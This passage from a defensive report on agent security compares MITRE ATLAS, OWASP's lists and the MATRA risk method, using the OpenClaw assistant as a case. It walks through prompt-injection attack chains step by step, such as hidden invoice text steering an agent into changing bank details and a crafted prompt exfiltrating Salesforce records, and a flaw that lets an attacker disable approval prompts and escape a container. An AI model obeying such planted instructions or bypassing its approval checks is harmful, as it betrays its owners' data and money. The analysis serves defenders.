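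ATLAS links techniques to mitigations, which are countermeasures that hinder them. PromptRiskDB, a website that republishes ATLAS entries, shows three mitigations for prompt injection: filters on the model's input, guidelines for refusing unsafe inputs, and training that steers the model away from them. All three only make an injection less likely to succeed, so a team following David C's advice would also limit the agent's tools.

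Case studies describe whole attacks as a sequence of techniques. The fake hotel bill sent to the expenses assistant would look like this:

| Step in the attack | ATLAS technique |
|---|---|
| The stranger hides instructions in white text on a white background | LLM Prompt Obfuscation |
| The assistant retrieves the bill and the model follows the instructions | LLM Prompt Injection: Indirect |
| The assistant changes the bank account for reimbursements | AI Agent Tool Invocation |
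| The assistant forwards ten invoices to an outside address | Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation |
| The firm pays the stranger | External Harms: Financial Harm |

OWASP's Top 10 would put most of this under a single entry, Agent Goal Hijack, which helps a manager decide whether the danger deserves money and attention. The ATLAS version helps an engineer find places to stop or detect the attack, but it doesn't include the attack's likelihood or cost, so a manager can't use it to judge whether this attack matters more than another.

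ATLAS also includes steps that do no harm by themselves, such as reading a company's technical blog to learn which models it uses. Every tactic is based on an adversary's aim, so ATLAS leaves out accidents. It has a technique for destroying data through an agent's tools, but the deletion of Jason Lemkin's database would not qualify because nobody was attacking him.

### The techniques added with Zenity

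ATLAS has covered attacks through a language model's tools since October 2023, originally under the name "LLM Plugin Compromise". Most of its agent techniques came later, through work with Zenity, the agent security company that also contributed to OWASP's lists. MITRE adapted entries from Zenity's open-source collection, the AI Agents Attack Matrix. Zenity counts seven new techniques and seven new sub-techniques in the first joint release. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) dates the release to September 2025, though some accounts give October. *Updates* lists the same 14 additions plus triggered prompt injection, and renames the plugin technique "AI Agent Tool Invocation".

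Several of the new techniques give an attacker lasting influence. In AI Agent Context Poisoning, the attacker manipulates the information that an agent's model draws on. The "memory" form affects future sessions, while the "thread" form affects the rest of one conversation, which may continue for a long time. Microsoft added the thread form to its taxonomy nine months later as session context contamination.

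Another technique, Modify AI Agent Configuration, targets the files that define an agent's instructions and tools. If a firm ran fifty expenses assistants from one shared file, an attacker who changed that file would affect all fifty. Clearing an assistant's memory or replacing the assistant would not help, because the changed file would still be loaded.

In RAG Credential Harvesting, an attacker uses an AI assistant to find passwords left in the documents it searches. An employee might write the password for a test server in a project plan, and the firm might add the project folder to the assistant's database. An attacker with access to the assistant can then ask it for the password without opening the folder. The simplest remedy is to scan documents for passwords before indexing them. A related technique takes credentials from the agent's configuration, where developers may store the keys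 for its tools.

An attacker also has to find out what an agent can do. ATLAS has separate entries for discovering an agent's data sources, its tools and its activation triggers, which are the events that make it start work. Zenity notes that an attacker can also use a list of tools to find routes for getting data out and to choose the most valuable agent to attack.

The remaining additions concern data theft. An attacker can prompt an agent to retrieve data from a document database or through its tools. The attacker can then use Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation, in which the agent puts the data into the input of a tool that can write or send something. The tool might send an email, edit a document, update a customer record or generate an image. Monitoring software that checks only whether the firm has approved the tool will miss the theft, so it also has to check what the agent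 is sending and to whom.

### Additions in 2026

The first update of 2026 added five more techniques that Zenity helped shape. Two extend earlier ideas. In AI Agent Tool Credential Harvesting, attackers look for passwords in services the agent can reach, such as SharePoint. In AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning, they plant false or malicious content where one of the agent's tools will fetch it. In a third technique, Data Destruction via AI Agent Tool Invocation, they use the agent's legitimate tools to delete files.

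AI Agent Clickbait targets agents that browse the web. An attacker designs a page to make the agent treat a harmful action as the next step of its task. Zenity gives the hypothetical example of a purchasing agent that researches suppliers. A supplier's page contains instructions in its metadata, which a browser doesn't display. The agent follows them, downloads a file and passes it to an internal tool. The attack is close to the indirect prompt injection that Greshake and colleagues demonstrated in 2023, but Zenity calls it a new class of attack. The difference is that the agent can now click, download and log in.

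The fifth technique, AI Service API, came from a case called SesameOp. Attackers with malicious software inside a victim's network need a way to send it commands, and defenders look for connections to suspicious servers. The SesameOp backdoor received its commands through OpenAI's Assistants API, so its traffic resembled that of a company using an AI service. This works even if the victim has no AI agents. ATLAS therefore includes some attacks that use AI services as well as attacks on AI systems, and a team has to separate the two before using ATLAS to assess its own agents.

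Later releases covered the supply chain in more detail. Entries from January and March describe tools that carry malicious instructions, hidden code or poisoned responses. MITRE's example is the fake Postmark server, which it classifies as a supply chain compromise.

A March entry, Agentic Resource Consumption, covers prompts that make an agent waste its owner's money, for instance by summarising the same text a thousand times or delegating a task to itself in an endless loop. An April entry covers agents' configuration files in public repositories. These files may contain system prompts, tool lists and passwords.

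The July release added the technique Modify Prompt Construction Logic. Some formats for distributing models include a template that combines the user's request, the system prompt and the tool descriptions into the model's input. An attacker can insert hidden instructions into this template without changing the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. A company that verified only the weights would find that they matched the original and still run a compromised agent.

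### A case study, step by step

In June 2025, Zenity's researchers extracted customer data from an agent built with Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for making agents. The agent could search a file of customer accounts and had a connection to Salesforce, where companies keep customer records. PromptRiskDB reproduces the ATLAS record of this attack. The technique names below come from matching its main steps to MITRE's definitions:

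1. **Discover AI Agent Configuration: Embedded Knowledge.** The researchers learned which data sources the agent could search.
2. **Discover AI Agent Configuration: Tool Definitions.** They learned which tools it had.
3. **LLM Prompt Crafting.** They used this knowledge to write a prompt that would collect customer data and send it out.
4. **LLM Prompt Injection.** The agent's model processed the prompt and followed it.
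5. **Data from AI Services: RAG Databases.** The prompt asked for every row and field of a file called "Customer Support Account Owners.csv", and the agent retrieved the entire file.
6. **Data from AI Services: AI Agent Tools.** The prompt asked for all Salesforce records, and the agent's "get-records" tool returned them.
7. **Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation.** The agent passed the data out through one of its own tools.

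The attack chain depended on more than the wording of the prompt. An agent that answers customers normally needs one customer's record at a time. If the Salesforce tool had been limited to five records per request, step 6 would have returned very little data, however persuasive the prompt was. A rule allowing the agent to send data only to the customer concerned would have blocked step 7. A filter for known injections works only at step 4, and an attacker can keep rewriting the prompt until it passes.

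Hirschberg (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS for AI Agent Attack Detection*, argues that ATLAS is not a detection plan, because it sorts techniques by the attacker's aim, while a monitoring team organises its work by the places it can watch. To detect step 5 of the attack, the team would have to find out which log captures the agent's file searches and whether it includes the number of rows. Hirschberg's company sells software that monitors running systems, but he acknowledges that such software cannot detect techniques used during a model's training.

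A second case has fewer steps that look like hacking. PromptRiskDB's *Living Off AI* summarises a demonstration by the security company Cato Networks against Jira Service Management, software that handles support requests. An outsider submits a support ticket containing instructions. An employee's agent later processes the ticket with the employee's access, which makes the agent a confused deputy. The record has eight steps but no linked CVE numbers, so a company that relied on CVE announcements to learn about new dangers might never hear of this attack.

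### How a technique enters ATLAS

Anyone can propose a technique, a mitigation or a case study to MITRE. Much of the recent material came through Secure AI, a project that MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense started in 2024. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) lists 16 participating organisations, including Microsoft, CrowdStrike, Siemens, HCA Healthcare and five banks. By the April 2026 update, the project had helped to add or revise more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques, 10 mitigations and 20 case studies. It also created new submission forms and moved ATLAS to monthly releases. The center also investigates individual systems, such as the OpenClaw agent (MITRE, 2026).

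The participants include companies that run AI systems as well as companies that protect them, so MITRE gets some evidence from outside the security industry. Security vendors have an interest in what ATLAS contains, as they do with OWASP's lists. Zenity writes that buyers increasingly check whether a security product's alerts refer to ATLAS techniques, so a company that helps write the entries also helps set the criteria customers use to compare its products. MITRE limits this influence somewhat by requiring vendors to show that an attack works before accepting it.

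### What the maturity grades mean

MITRE introduced its "technique maturity" grades in the same release as the first Zenity techniques. A technique is *feasible* if it has worked in a research or academic setting, *demonstrated* if it has worked in a red-team exercise or another test on a realistic AI system, and *realised* if an attacker has used it against an AI system in a real incident. Users can filter the matrix by grade.

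The July data file has a grade for each technique. Among the entries numbered up to AML.T0075, six apply only to agents:

| Grade | Number | Techniques |
|---|---|---|
| Feasible | 1 | Agentic Resource Consumption |
| Demonstrated | 3 | Acquiring public agent configuration files, triggered prompt injection, AI Agent Tool Invocation |
| Realised | 2 | Compromising an agent tool in the supply chain, getting a victim to use a poisoned tool |

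Most of the techniques from the work with Zenity have higher numbers, so these six are not the total for ATLAS. The two realised techniques are two sides of one kind of attack, in which an attacker supplies a malicious tool and a victim then uses it.

MITRE grades direct prompt injection as realised but indirect prompt injection only as demonstrated. This agrees with the events behind OWASP's Top 10, where researchers, not criminals, produced EchoLeak and the GitHub exploit. Microsoft's red team found the indirect form the most reliable way into a system, so its lower grade does not mean it is less dangerous. The grade reflects who has used a technique, not how often it works or how much damage it does. One known incident is enough for the top grade, so a method used once can receive the same grade as one used every day.

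Some grades also look inconsistent. ATLAS grades extracting a model's system prompt as feasible and discovering the system prompt as demonstrated, though the two entries describe nearly the same act. Microsoft's red team often got such details from deployed agents just by asking, so the lower grade seems out of date.

MITRE grades phishing with deepfakes, which are AI-made imitations of a real person's voice or face, as feasible rather than realised. Yet the same entry cites a deepfake fraud that reportedly cost the engineering firm Arup $25 million. This may be because a realised technique has to target an AI system, and the Arup fraud targeted employees. A finance department that filtered the matrix for realised techniques would therefore miss a method that criminals already use.

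### Growth from 2021 to 2026

MITRE (2021) launched ATLAS with 30 techniques. The figures for November 2025 come from Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained*. MITRE (2026) confirms the number of techniques for May 2026, and CyberDefenders' *What Is MITRE ATLAS?* supplies the other figures for that month.

| Release | Techniques | Sub-techniques | Case studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2021 (2.0.0) | 30 | 17 | 13 |
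| September 2025 (5.0.0) | 66 | 46 | 33 |
| November 2025 (5.1.0) | 84 | 56 | 42 |
| May 2026 (2026.05) | 101 | about 69 | 57 |

ATLAS gained 35 techniques in the eight months to May 2026, almost as many as in the four years before. The July release added more techniques and kept the same 16 tactics. Mitigations grew more slowly, from 26 in September 2025 to 35 by August 2026. EC-Council, which certifies security professionals, described ATLAS that month and gave the number of techniques as 170. That figure includes sub-techniques, so it isn't comparable with counts that leave them out.

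Some additions to ATLAS are old methods that it had not yet included, such as getting a user to click a malicious link. The Secure AI project and the agreement with Zenity also gave MITRE more people to write entries. The growth of ATLAS therefore doesn't measure how much more often people attack AI systems.

Not all of the 57 case studies record crimes. PromptRiskDB labels both the Copilot Studio and the Jira case as exercises. Both attacks worked, but researchers carried them out. Other descriptions of the case studies don't make this distinction. CyberDefenders calls them "real attacks on real systems", and Vectra AI and EC-Council call them "real-world" cases.

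### Evidence and delay

A catalogue that requires evidence will always lag somewhat behind new attacks. Greshake and colleagues described indirect prompt injection in February 2023, and ATLAS added it in October. Johann Rehberger published his attack on Gemini's memory in February 2025, and ATLAS added an entry on memory poisoning in September. The malicious Postmark server appeared in September 2025, and ATLAS had an entry on poisoned agent tools by the end of January 2026. These delays of four to eight months are long for companies that add new tools to their agents every week. OWASP, which did not wait for incidents, published its entry on memory poisoning in the same month as Rehberger's attack.

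MITRE's monthly releases reduce the time between an attack's publication and its entry in ATLAS, but MITRE cannot shorten the time before publication. If nobody outside the developer's company has tested a new kind of agent, its first users will find no techniques for it in ATLAS, and the first person to discover one may be a criminal who has no wish to publish it.

The feasible grade weakens this criticism because it lets in methods that have worked only in research, so defenders can learn about a technique before anyone is attacked with it. Agentic Resource Consumption, for example, entered ATLAS without a known attack. Requiring evidence also doesn't always make a catalogue slower. ATLAS had an entry on abusing a language model's tools sixteen months before OWASP published its first list for agents.

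Forecasts like those of Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt have drawbacks too. They don't show which threats are urgent, and Microsoft's own tests disproved some of its predictions. An ATLAS entry describes an attack that has already worked, which a security team can try against its own agent.

*MITRE ATLAS* (2026), by the consultancy Thoughtworks, recommends ATLAS for threat modelling because it gives teams a shared vocabulary. Thoughtworks has found that teams without one often overlook risks or reduce them to a box-ticking exercise. A shared vocabulary helps even if ATLAS is incomplete, but a team that treats the matrix as a full list of dangers could still end up ticking boxes.

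Before a new agent launches, forecasts from OWASP and Microsoft are more useful than ATLAS for decisions that are hard to change later, such as whether to give the agent long-term memory. Once the agent is running, the team can use ATLAS to choose which attacks to test first and check each monthly release for techniques that apply to the agent's tools. A technique's low grade is a weak reason to skip a test that takes an afternoon, especially if the agent can make payments.

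## How analysts applied the catalogues to the OpenClaw agent

OpenClaw is an open-source personal assistant that people run on their own computers. The owner sends it requests through a messaging service such as Telegram or WhatsApp, and a program called the gateway passes them to a language model. The model can run commands, edit files, browse the web and send messages. Its uses include clearing an inbox, managing a calendar and checking in for flights (MITRE, 2026). Within a few months of OpenClaw becoming popular, MITRE traced attacks on it, the OpenClaw community wrote a threat model, and a group of academic and industry researchers estimated the risks to one owner. Their results show how much a catalogue helps an analyst protect a particular agent.

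The Austrian developer Peter Steinberger created the assistant under the name Clawdbot. It launched publicly in November 2025, according to the University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification*. In late January 2026 it became Moltbot, after Anthropic raised trademark concerns, and then OpenClaw within the same week. Some security records therefore still use the older names. The security company AISLE reported 200,000 stars on GitHub in February. Stars are bookmarks, so they measure interest more than use. AISLE also wrote, without giving a source, that millions of people were running OpenClaw.

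### Counting exposed instances

By default, OpenClaw's control page is available only on the computer that runs it. Some owners put the page on the public internet, and security companies call the result an exposed instance. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* reported 21,639 exposed instances on 31 January 2026, up from around 1,000 less than a week earlier. Censys, which scans the internet, identified them by the title of the control page. Most of the pages still required a secret token before a visitor could do anything.

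Cruz, in *OpenClaw (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*, observed more than 30,000 instances for the company Bitsight between 27 January and 8 February. Because the count covers the whole period, it may include instances that had already gone offline. SecurityScorecard's *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface* reported more than 40,000 in the first 24 hours of scanning. The often repeated figure of 135,000 also comes from SecurityScorecard, according to *More than 135,000 OpenClaw instances exposed to internet in latest vibe-coded disaster*. The company's public dashboard updates every 15 minutes, so its totals depend on when someone checks it.

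Some figures changed meaning as others repeated them. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* reported SecurityScorecard's early count of 40,214 exposed instances on 28,663 internet addresses. In April, Çelebi (2026) wrote that hackers had compromised more than 28,000 systems, but an exposed address is only one that an attacker could try to break into. Sources also differ on the share of instances that were vulnerable, with Infosecurity Magazine reporting 63% and SecurityScorecard's own post giving 35.4%.

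It is unclear whether exposure then rose or fell. longform.social attributes a count of 63,070 on 31 March to Censys and describes a fall of about 53% from the peak of 135,000, but the two counts come from different companies using different methods. Censys' two counts alone would suggest that exposure had nearly tripled since January, unless Censys also changed its method. *ASTELD* (2026), which proposes a classification of agents, reports more than 500,000 instances in late March, about eight times the Censys figure for the same period. It adds that attackers could directly exploit more than 15,000 of them. Clawspiral's *OpenClaw's Security Crisis* (2026), an anonymous page, gives the same 15,000 but out of a total of 135,000. A risk assessment should not rely on the 500,000 figure, which is far above the scanning companies' counts.

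### Malicious skills and the one-click flaw

Owners extend OpenClaw with "skills", packages of instructions and code that they download from a marketplace called ClawHub. An installed skill has the same privileges as the agent. At the start of February, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenSourceMalware had found 14 fake skills, uploaded within days, that posed as cryptocurrency trading tools and infected computers. Koi Security, the company that analysed the fake Postmark server, reported a larger figure of 341 malicious skills, and the SANS Internet Storm Center listed that report in its daily notes. Clawspiral gives the marketplace's total as 2,857 skills, which would make almost 12% of them malicious. In the summer, *Multiple malicious OpenClaw skills found online* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported further cases, including two programs that steal information from Macs. Criminals carried out these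 attacks. The counts of malicious skills don't show how many people installed them.

The best-known flaw in OpenClaw itself is CVE-2026-25253. Its official record, MITRE's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026), rates its severity at 8.8 out of 10 and lists all versions before 2026.1.29 as affected. The control page accepted a gateway address from a web link and connected to it without asking the owner. When it connected, it sent the owner's token, which gave an attacker who controlled the address access to the agent.

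depthfirst's *1-Click RCE To Steal Your OpenClaw Data and Keys (CVE-2026-25253)* (2026), by the security company that reported the flaw, explains why the damage could go further. The token also gave access to the safety settings. Its holder could turn off approval requests, move commands out of their isolated container and run any code on the owner's computer. The owner only had to visit one malicious page. OpenClaw's developers fixed the flaw by making the control page ask before it connects to a new gateway. On 3 February the American cybersecurity agency CISA recorded a working demonstration but no known attacks.

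GitLab's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026) notes that the attack also worked on instances that were not exposed to the internet, because the owner's browser made the connection from inside. Counts of exposed instances therefore leave out many people who were at risk. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (2026) discusses the flaw under insecure defaults and excessive privileges, a category it takes partly from OWASP's work. An owner who followed the usual advice for that category by taking the control page off the internet would have remained vulnerable until they installed the update.

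### MITRE's investigation

MITRE published its OpenClaw investigation on 9 February 2026, about two weeks after the earliest of the four cases it examined. The table's last column comes from comparing MITRE's summaries with the techniques MITRE found most often.

| Date | What researchers did | Common techniques involved |
|---|---|---|
| 25 January | Found hundreds of exposed control pages, read stored credentials and gave an agent commands through its chat | Direct prompt injection, tool invocation |
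| 26 January | Published a skill with a malicious prompt hidden inside it | Indirect prompt injection, tool invocation |
| 1 February | Took over an agent through the one-click flaw | Changed configuration |
| 3 February | Used a web page to plant lasting instructions, through which they could send the agent new commands | Indirect prompt injection, tool invocation, changed configuration |

MITRE calls these four cases "critical incidents", but researchers carried out all of them. In the second case, the researchers also exploited weaknesses in the marketplace to make their skill look trustworthy, and MITRE reports more than 4,000 downloads within an hour. A download count obtained this way is poor evidence of 4,000 users. The four cases do not include the criminals' fake skills, although Fortune had reported some of those six days before MITRE published.

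For each case, MITRE's staff wrote out the attack as a sequence of ATLAS techniques. PromptRiskDB's *Exposed ClawdBot Control Interfaces Leads to Credential Access and Execution* lists ten steps and ten techniques for the first case. The staff then combined the four sequences into one graph and looked for techniques that recurred. In *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques*, Sundar (2026) calls the recurring techniques "chokepoint techniques" and names prompt injection (direct and indirect), tool invocation and changes to the agent's configuration as the common ones.

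A defender with limited time would start with these shared techniques because one measure can interrupt several attacks. If the owner prevented the agent and its control page from changing the approval settings, the one-click attack could no longer turn off approval requests. An alert on every change to the agent's configuration or standing instructions could expose both the one-click attack and the planted instructions of 3 February.

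Strictly, a chokepoint is a step that no attack can avoid, and none of the three meets that standard. The one-click attack required no prompt injection, so even a perfect filter for planted text would have missed it. MITRE counts how often a technique appears in four demonstrations, and that count depends on what researchers found interesting to try. MITRE also uses a technique's maturity grade to estimate its likelihood, although the grades do not measure likelihood.

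The chokepoints also differ in how easily a defender can close them. Nobody can rule out prompt injection, and an agent without tools would be of little use as an assistant. For both prompt injection and tool use, MITRE recommends restricting the tools an agent can call while it processes untrusted data. Locking the configuration looks easier, because an assistant rarely needs to change its own safety settings. But MITRE's table lists no countermeasure for configuration changes, only a note that the matter was still under investigation.

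MITRE reports seven new techniques "unique to OpenClaw" but doesn't mark which ones they are. Several entries in its table, including the one for changing an agent's configuration, date from 2025. The seven probably include conventional methods that ATLAS had not yet applied to agents, such as escaping from a container to the computer that runs it. MITRE also says that all the techniques had been demonstrated or realised elsewhere, which is hard to reconcile with "unique". The seven may have been new to ATLAS, but other agents could also be vulnerable to them.

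For those defenders, the most useful part of the table may be its notes on OpenClaw's design. The agent stores web pages, the owner's commands and the output of skills in the same memory, with no record of which to trust and no expiry date. It also reads outside text and can carry out powerful actions. These notes explain why the techniques work, and a team can check whether its own agent has the same weaknesses.

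### The OpenClaw community's threat model

The OpenClaw community has also used ATLAS to examine its own software. OpenClaw's *Threat model (MITRE ATLAS)* lists 22 threats, including password collection by a malicious skill and an attacker's search for exposed gateways. It rates 13 of them by likelihood and impact. Direct prompt injection and malicious skills rank highest, with high likelihood and critical impact. The most urgent recommendations are to run skills in a sandbox and to check the agent's output before sensitive actions.

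The threat model corresponds only loosely to ATLAS. It assigns its 22 threats to nine ATLAS entries, none of which is among the entries on agents' tools, memory or configuration that MITRE has added since 2025. For example, it classifies tampering with the configuration under supply chain attacks on data, so a reader who followed that reference would not find the technique MITRE had identified as a chokepoint.

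The scores also contain judgements that the matrix doesn't explain. Password theft by a skill and command execution after prompt injection both have medium likelihood and critical impact, yet the first has a risk rating of critical and the second a rating of high. There may be a good reason for the difference, but an owner would need to know it to adapt the scores to their own computer.

### MATRA: starting from what the owner could lose

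*MATRA* (Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues, 2026) began with the losses an owner would want to avoid, rather than with attacks as MITRE's investigation did. Its method, Modeling Attacks and Threats for Risk Assessment, adapts NIST's risk assessment guide to AI agents.

Their example is a hypothetical developer who runs an online booking platform alone and uses OpenClaw as an assistant. The developer gives it instructions over Telegram, and a plugin lets it read and answer customers' emails. The agent can run commands, and its workspace contains the password to the live database, which holds customers' details, bookings and invoices. The settings follow OpenClaw's documentation.

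An analyst diagrams how data moves through the system and lists the assets that need protection, seven for the booking platform. For each asset, the owner rates the harm if somebody reads it, alters it or makes it unavailable. The platform had nine harmful outcomes, eight of them high-impact. The analyst then decides who or what could cause these outcomes. Van hamme and colleagues chose a malicious customer, a competitor, an opportunistic outsider and an accident.

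Next comes an attack tree for each outcome, a diagram that breaks it down into the steps needed to bring it about. For stolen customer records, the tree has these levels:

1. **Outcome:** customers' records leave the system.
2. **Objectives:** the attacker must manipulate the model and also get the data out. One without the other does no harm of this kind.
3. **Techniques:** indirect prompt injection, for example, would achieve the first objective.
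4. **Vectors:** these are the routes available in this particular system, such as instructions hidden in an email to customer support.

For the third level, Van hamme and colleagues consulted OWASP's lists, ATLAS, and publications by NIST, the Cloud Security Alliance and Cisco, and selected the techniques that applied. The fourth level has to come from the diagram because no general catalogue could list the developer's support inbox.

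Each vector receives a likelihood of low, moderate or high. This depends on whether the attacker has the necessary skill and whether existing controls would stop the attempt. An attacker will choose the easiest route, so an objective has the likelihood of its likeliest vector. All objectives must succeed, so the outcome has the likelihood of its least likely objective:

*likelihood of the outcome = the minimum, across objectives, of the maximum likelihood among each objective's vectors*

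A table combines this result with the impact to give a risk score from 1 to 9. When the impact is high, a low likelihood gives a score of 3, a moderate likelihood gives 6 and a high likelihood gives 9.

| Harm and cause | Controls | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious customer steals customers' records | None | Very high (9) |
| Malicious customer steals customers' records | Commands run in a container without network access | Very high (9) |
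| Malicious customer steals customers' records | The same container, a list of permitted email recipients, and removal of links that carry data | Moderate (3) |
| Competitor overloads the database | None | Very high (9) |
| Competitor overloads the database | Limits on the cost, duration and number of queries | Moderate (3) |
| Agent corrupts booking records by accident | None | High (6) |
| Agent corrupts booking records by accident | Database account that can only read | Moderate (3) |

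The container doesn't change the first score because OpenClaw's messaging tool runs outside it. The agent could still email the records to the attacker. It could also write them into the address of an image, which Telegram would load automatically, much as EchoLeak did with Copilot. The easiest remaining vector is therefore as likely as before. The container does reduce the total number of vectors, so Van hamme and colleagues recommend looking at all of them as well as the most likely one.

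In the accidental case, the developer asks the agent to cancel unpaid bookings older than 90 days. The agent writes a database command that omits the "unpaid" condition and cancels every booking older than 90 days. Customers receive false notices, and the payment system tries to refund their bookings. A read-only account would prevent this, but it would also stop the agent from cancelling the unpaid bookings. Van hamme and colleagues suggest keeping the feature but having a person confirm each change before the database makes it permanent.

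### How much the scores can support

The risk scores are labels for positions in a table, and the likelihoods behind them are expert judgements, so a fall from 9 to 3 doesn't mean that two-thirds of the risk has gone. Nobody tested the controls by attacking the booking platform with and without them.

The rule for combining likelihoods is also a simplification, and it can understate or overstate an attacker's chance of success. If an attacker had three independent routes and each worked 30% of the time, at least one would work about 66% of the time, but the rule would give 30%. Van hamme and colleagues acknowledge that several moderate routes may add up to more than the score shows. If an attacker instead had to achieve two independent objectives, each with a 50% chance, both would succeed only 25% of the time, but the rule would give 50%.

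Test results could replace some of the judgements. *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (2026) ran 205 attacks on QClaw, one of those variants, and 113 (about 55%) succeeded. Attempts to steal data worked 80% of the time, and attempts to avoid detection worked 36% of the time. These rates depend on which attacks the testers chose and how they set up QClaw, so the developer would have to repeat the relevant tests on the booking system.

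A score also depends on the settings the analyst assumes. MATRA's example assumes that the sandbox is off, which Van hamme and colleagues describe as the default, and that the agent acts without asking. OpenClaw's threat model lists a Docker sandbox as the default. depthfirst describes the container as optional but found that OpenClaw did ask before running dangerous commands. OpenClaw changes quickly, so each description may have been accurate at some point. According to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning security dumpster fire* (2026), version 2.0, released in August, added a sandbox for untrusted code but left it off by default. Owners should check their own settings before using anyone's score.

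### What the catalogues supplied and what the analysts added

MITRE took the names of most techniques, their maturity grades and many of the countermeasures from ATLAS. MITRE's staff still had to choose the cases, work out the order of steps and identify the features of OpenClaw that made each step possible. The MATRA analysts took less from the catalogues. They drew candidate techniques from them but worked out the assets, losses, attackers, routes and likelihoods themselves. This took more work, but it let them find that the risk from email would remain even if the agent ran in a container, which is specific to that system and appears in no catalogue.

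Each analysis also missed something the other included. ATLAS covers only adversaries, so an analyst who relied on it alone would miss the wrongly cancelled bookings. MATRA's four threat sources do not include the publisher of a malicious skill. The developer in the example uses an email plugin from the community, and malicious skills are the best-documented way criminals have attacked OpenClaw's users. Adding a malicious supplier to the list would be sensible, and NIST's categories already allow for one.

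The two analyses mostly agree on defences. Both recommend giving the agent fewer privileges and restricting its tools, and both include human approval for some damaging actions. MITRE also lists guardrails, which filter a model's input and output, against many of the techniques. Van hamme and colleagues give such filters a smaller role. In their trees, the likelihood of a successful injection stays high whatever the developer does, because the agent has to read customers' emails, and the score falls only when the data cannot get out. The trees are the better guide to what the booking platform should do first. MITRE's chokepoints are more useful to someone who defends many OpenClaw installations and cannot draw a tree for each.

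Jamieson O'Reilly, the researcher behind MITRE's first case, similarly told 404 Media in January that an agent that only needs to read code should not be able to change live servers.

Neither approach replaces reading the code. An analyst can use a catalogue to decide to look for excessive privileges, but has to read the code to find where it grants them. depthfirst found the one-click flaw by tracing how OpenClaw handled a web address, before MITRE had a case to analyse. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026) summarises a later review by the security company Trail of Bits, which confirmed 24 vulnerabilities, two of them of high severity and none critical. In some, a permission did not carry over correctly from one step of a request to the next, and in others OpenClaw checked one resource and then acted on another.

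## Counting incidents and polling experts to rank the risks

The analysts who scored OpenClaw's risks used their own judgement to estimate how likely each attack was. Counts of past incidents could replace some of that judgement, provided the recorded incidents resemble what happens to agents in general. OWASP tried this in the 2026 edition of its Top 10 for LLM Applications, published in early August. The list covers all software built on large language models (LLMs), including many programs that are not agents. Earlier editions relied on practitioners' votes alone.

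### How OWASP combined votes and incidents

In its press release, the OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026) mentions "thousands" of incidents but gives neither the exact count nor its weight in the ranking. Steve Wilson, who founded the list, supplied the counts to ReversingLabs, a software security company, which also reports how the project leaders explained the weights. The procedure had four steps:

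1. Hundreds of practitioners voted on which risks matter most.
2. OWASP collected records of 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harm involving AI.
3. It built classifiers, which are programs that read each record and assign it to a category. They found enough detail in 6,639 records (86%) and set aside the other 1,075.
4. OWASP gave the vote three-quarters of the weight and the incidents one quarter, and ordered the categories by the result.

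The project leaders gave the vote more weight because the list is meant to express a consensus, which one noisy year of data could otherwise overturn. They considered the incident record's 25% weight enough to move an entry when the vote and the record differ widely. That is a reasonable compromise, but no calculation shows that 25% is better than 10% or 50%. The vote and the record also aren't independent, since practitioners have read about many of the same incidents.

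### A worked example

An invented list of four risks shows how a category with few incidents can still rank first. Wilson's account gives no formula, so the example assumes that voters score each risk from 0 to 100 and that the category with the most incidents gets an incident score of 100.

| Risk | Vote score | Incidents | Incident score | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted instructions | 95 | 60 | 10 | 73.75 |
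| Leaked data | 60 | 600 | 100 | 70 |
| Excessive permissions | 70 | 300 | 50 | 65 |
| Wrong answers | 30 | 540 | 90 | 45 |

For planted instructions, the score is 0.75 × 95 + 0.25 × 10 = 73.75. The category ranks first even though it has only 4% of the 1,500 incidents. With these weights, one category stays ahead of another if its lead in the vote is more than a third of its deficit in the incident score. Planted instructions lead leaked data by 35 points in the vote and trail it by 90 in the incident score.

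The ranking depends heavily on how much weight the vote and the incidents each get. If the vote counted for less than 72%, leaked data would come first. If the vote and the incidents counted equally, planted instructions would come last.

OWASP probably used scores, because averaging ranks would have produced a different list. *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (Coker, 2026) reports that prompt injection came first in the vote but would not have made the top ten on incidents alone. Its incident rank was therefore eleventh at best, which gives a weighted average of at least 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5. Sensitive information disclosure, which finished second, ranked similarly in the vote and the incident record. If it ranked second in both, its average would be 2, which would put it ahead of prompt injection.

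Another possibility is that the project leaders adjusted the result. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) attributes prompt injection's staying first mainly to OWASP's explanation for the low incident count, but ReversingLabs reports that the weighting determined every position. Outsiders would need the formula and each category's scores to check.

### What changed for agents

| 2026 rank | Entry | 2025 rank |
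|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt injection | 1 |
| 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | 2 |
| 3 | Excessive agency | 6 |
| 4 | Supply chain | 3 |
| 5 | Data and model poisoning | 4 |
| 6 | Unbounded consumption | 10 |
| 7 | Misinformation | 9 |
| 8 | Hidden context exposure (formerly system prompt leakage) | 7 |
| 9 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | 8 |
| 10 | Improper output handling | 5 |

Excessive agency means that a model's wrong or manipulated output can do damage because the program around it has too many functions, permissions or freedoms. Respan (2026), a company that sells tests for agents, gives the example of an extension that only needs to read a mailbox but can also send email. Respan says the entry rose from sixth to third because the vote and the incidents both supported a higher rank.

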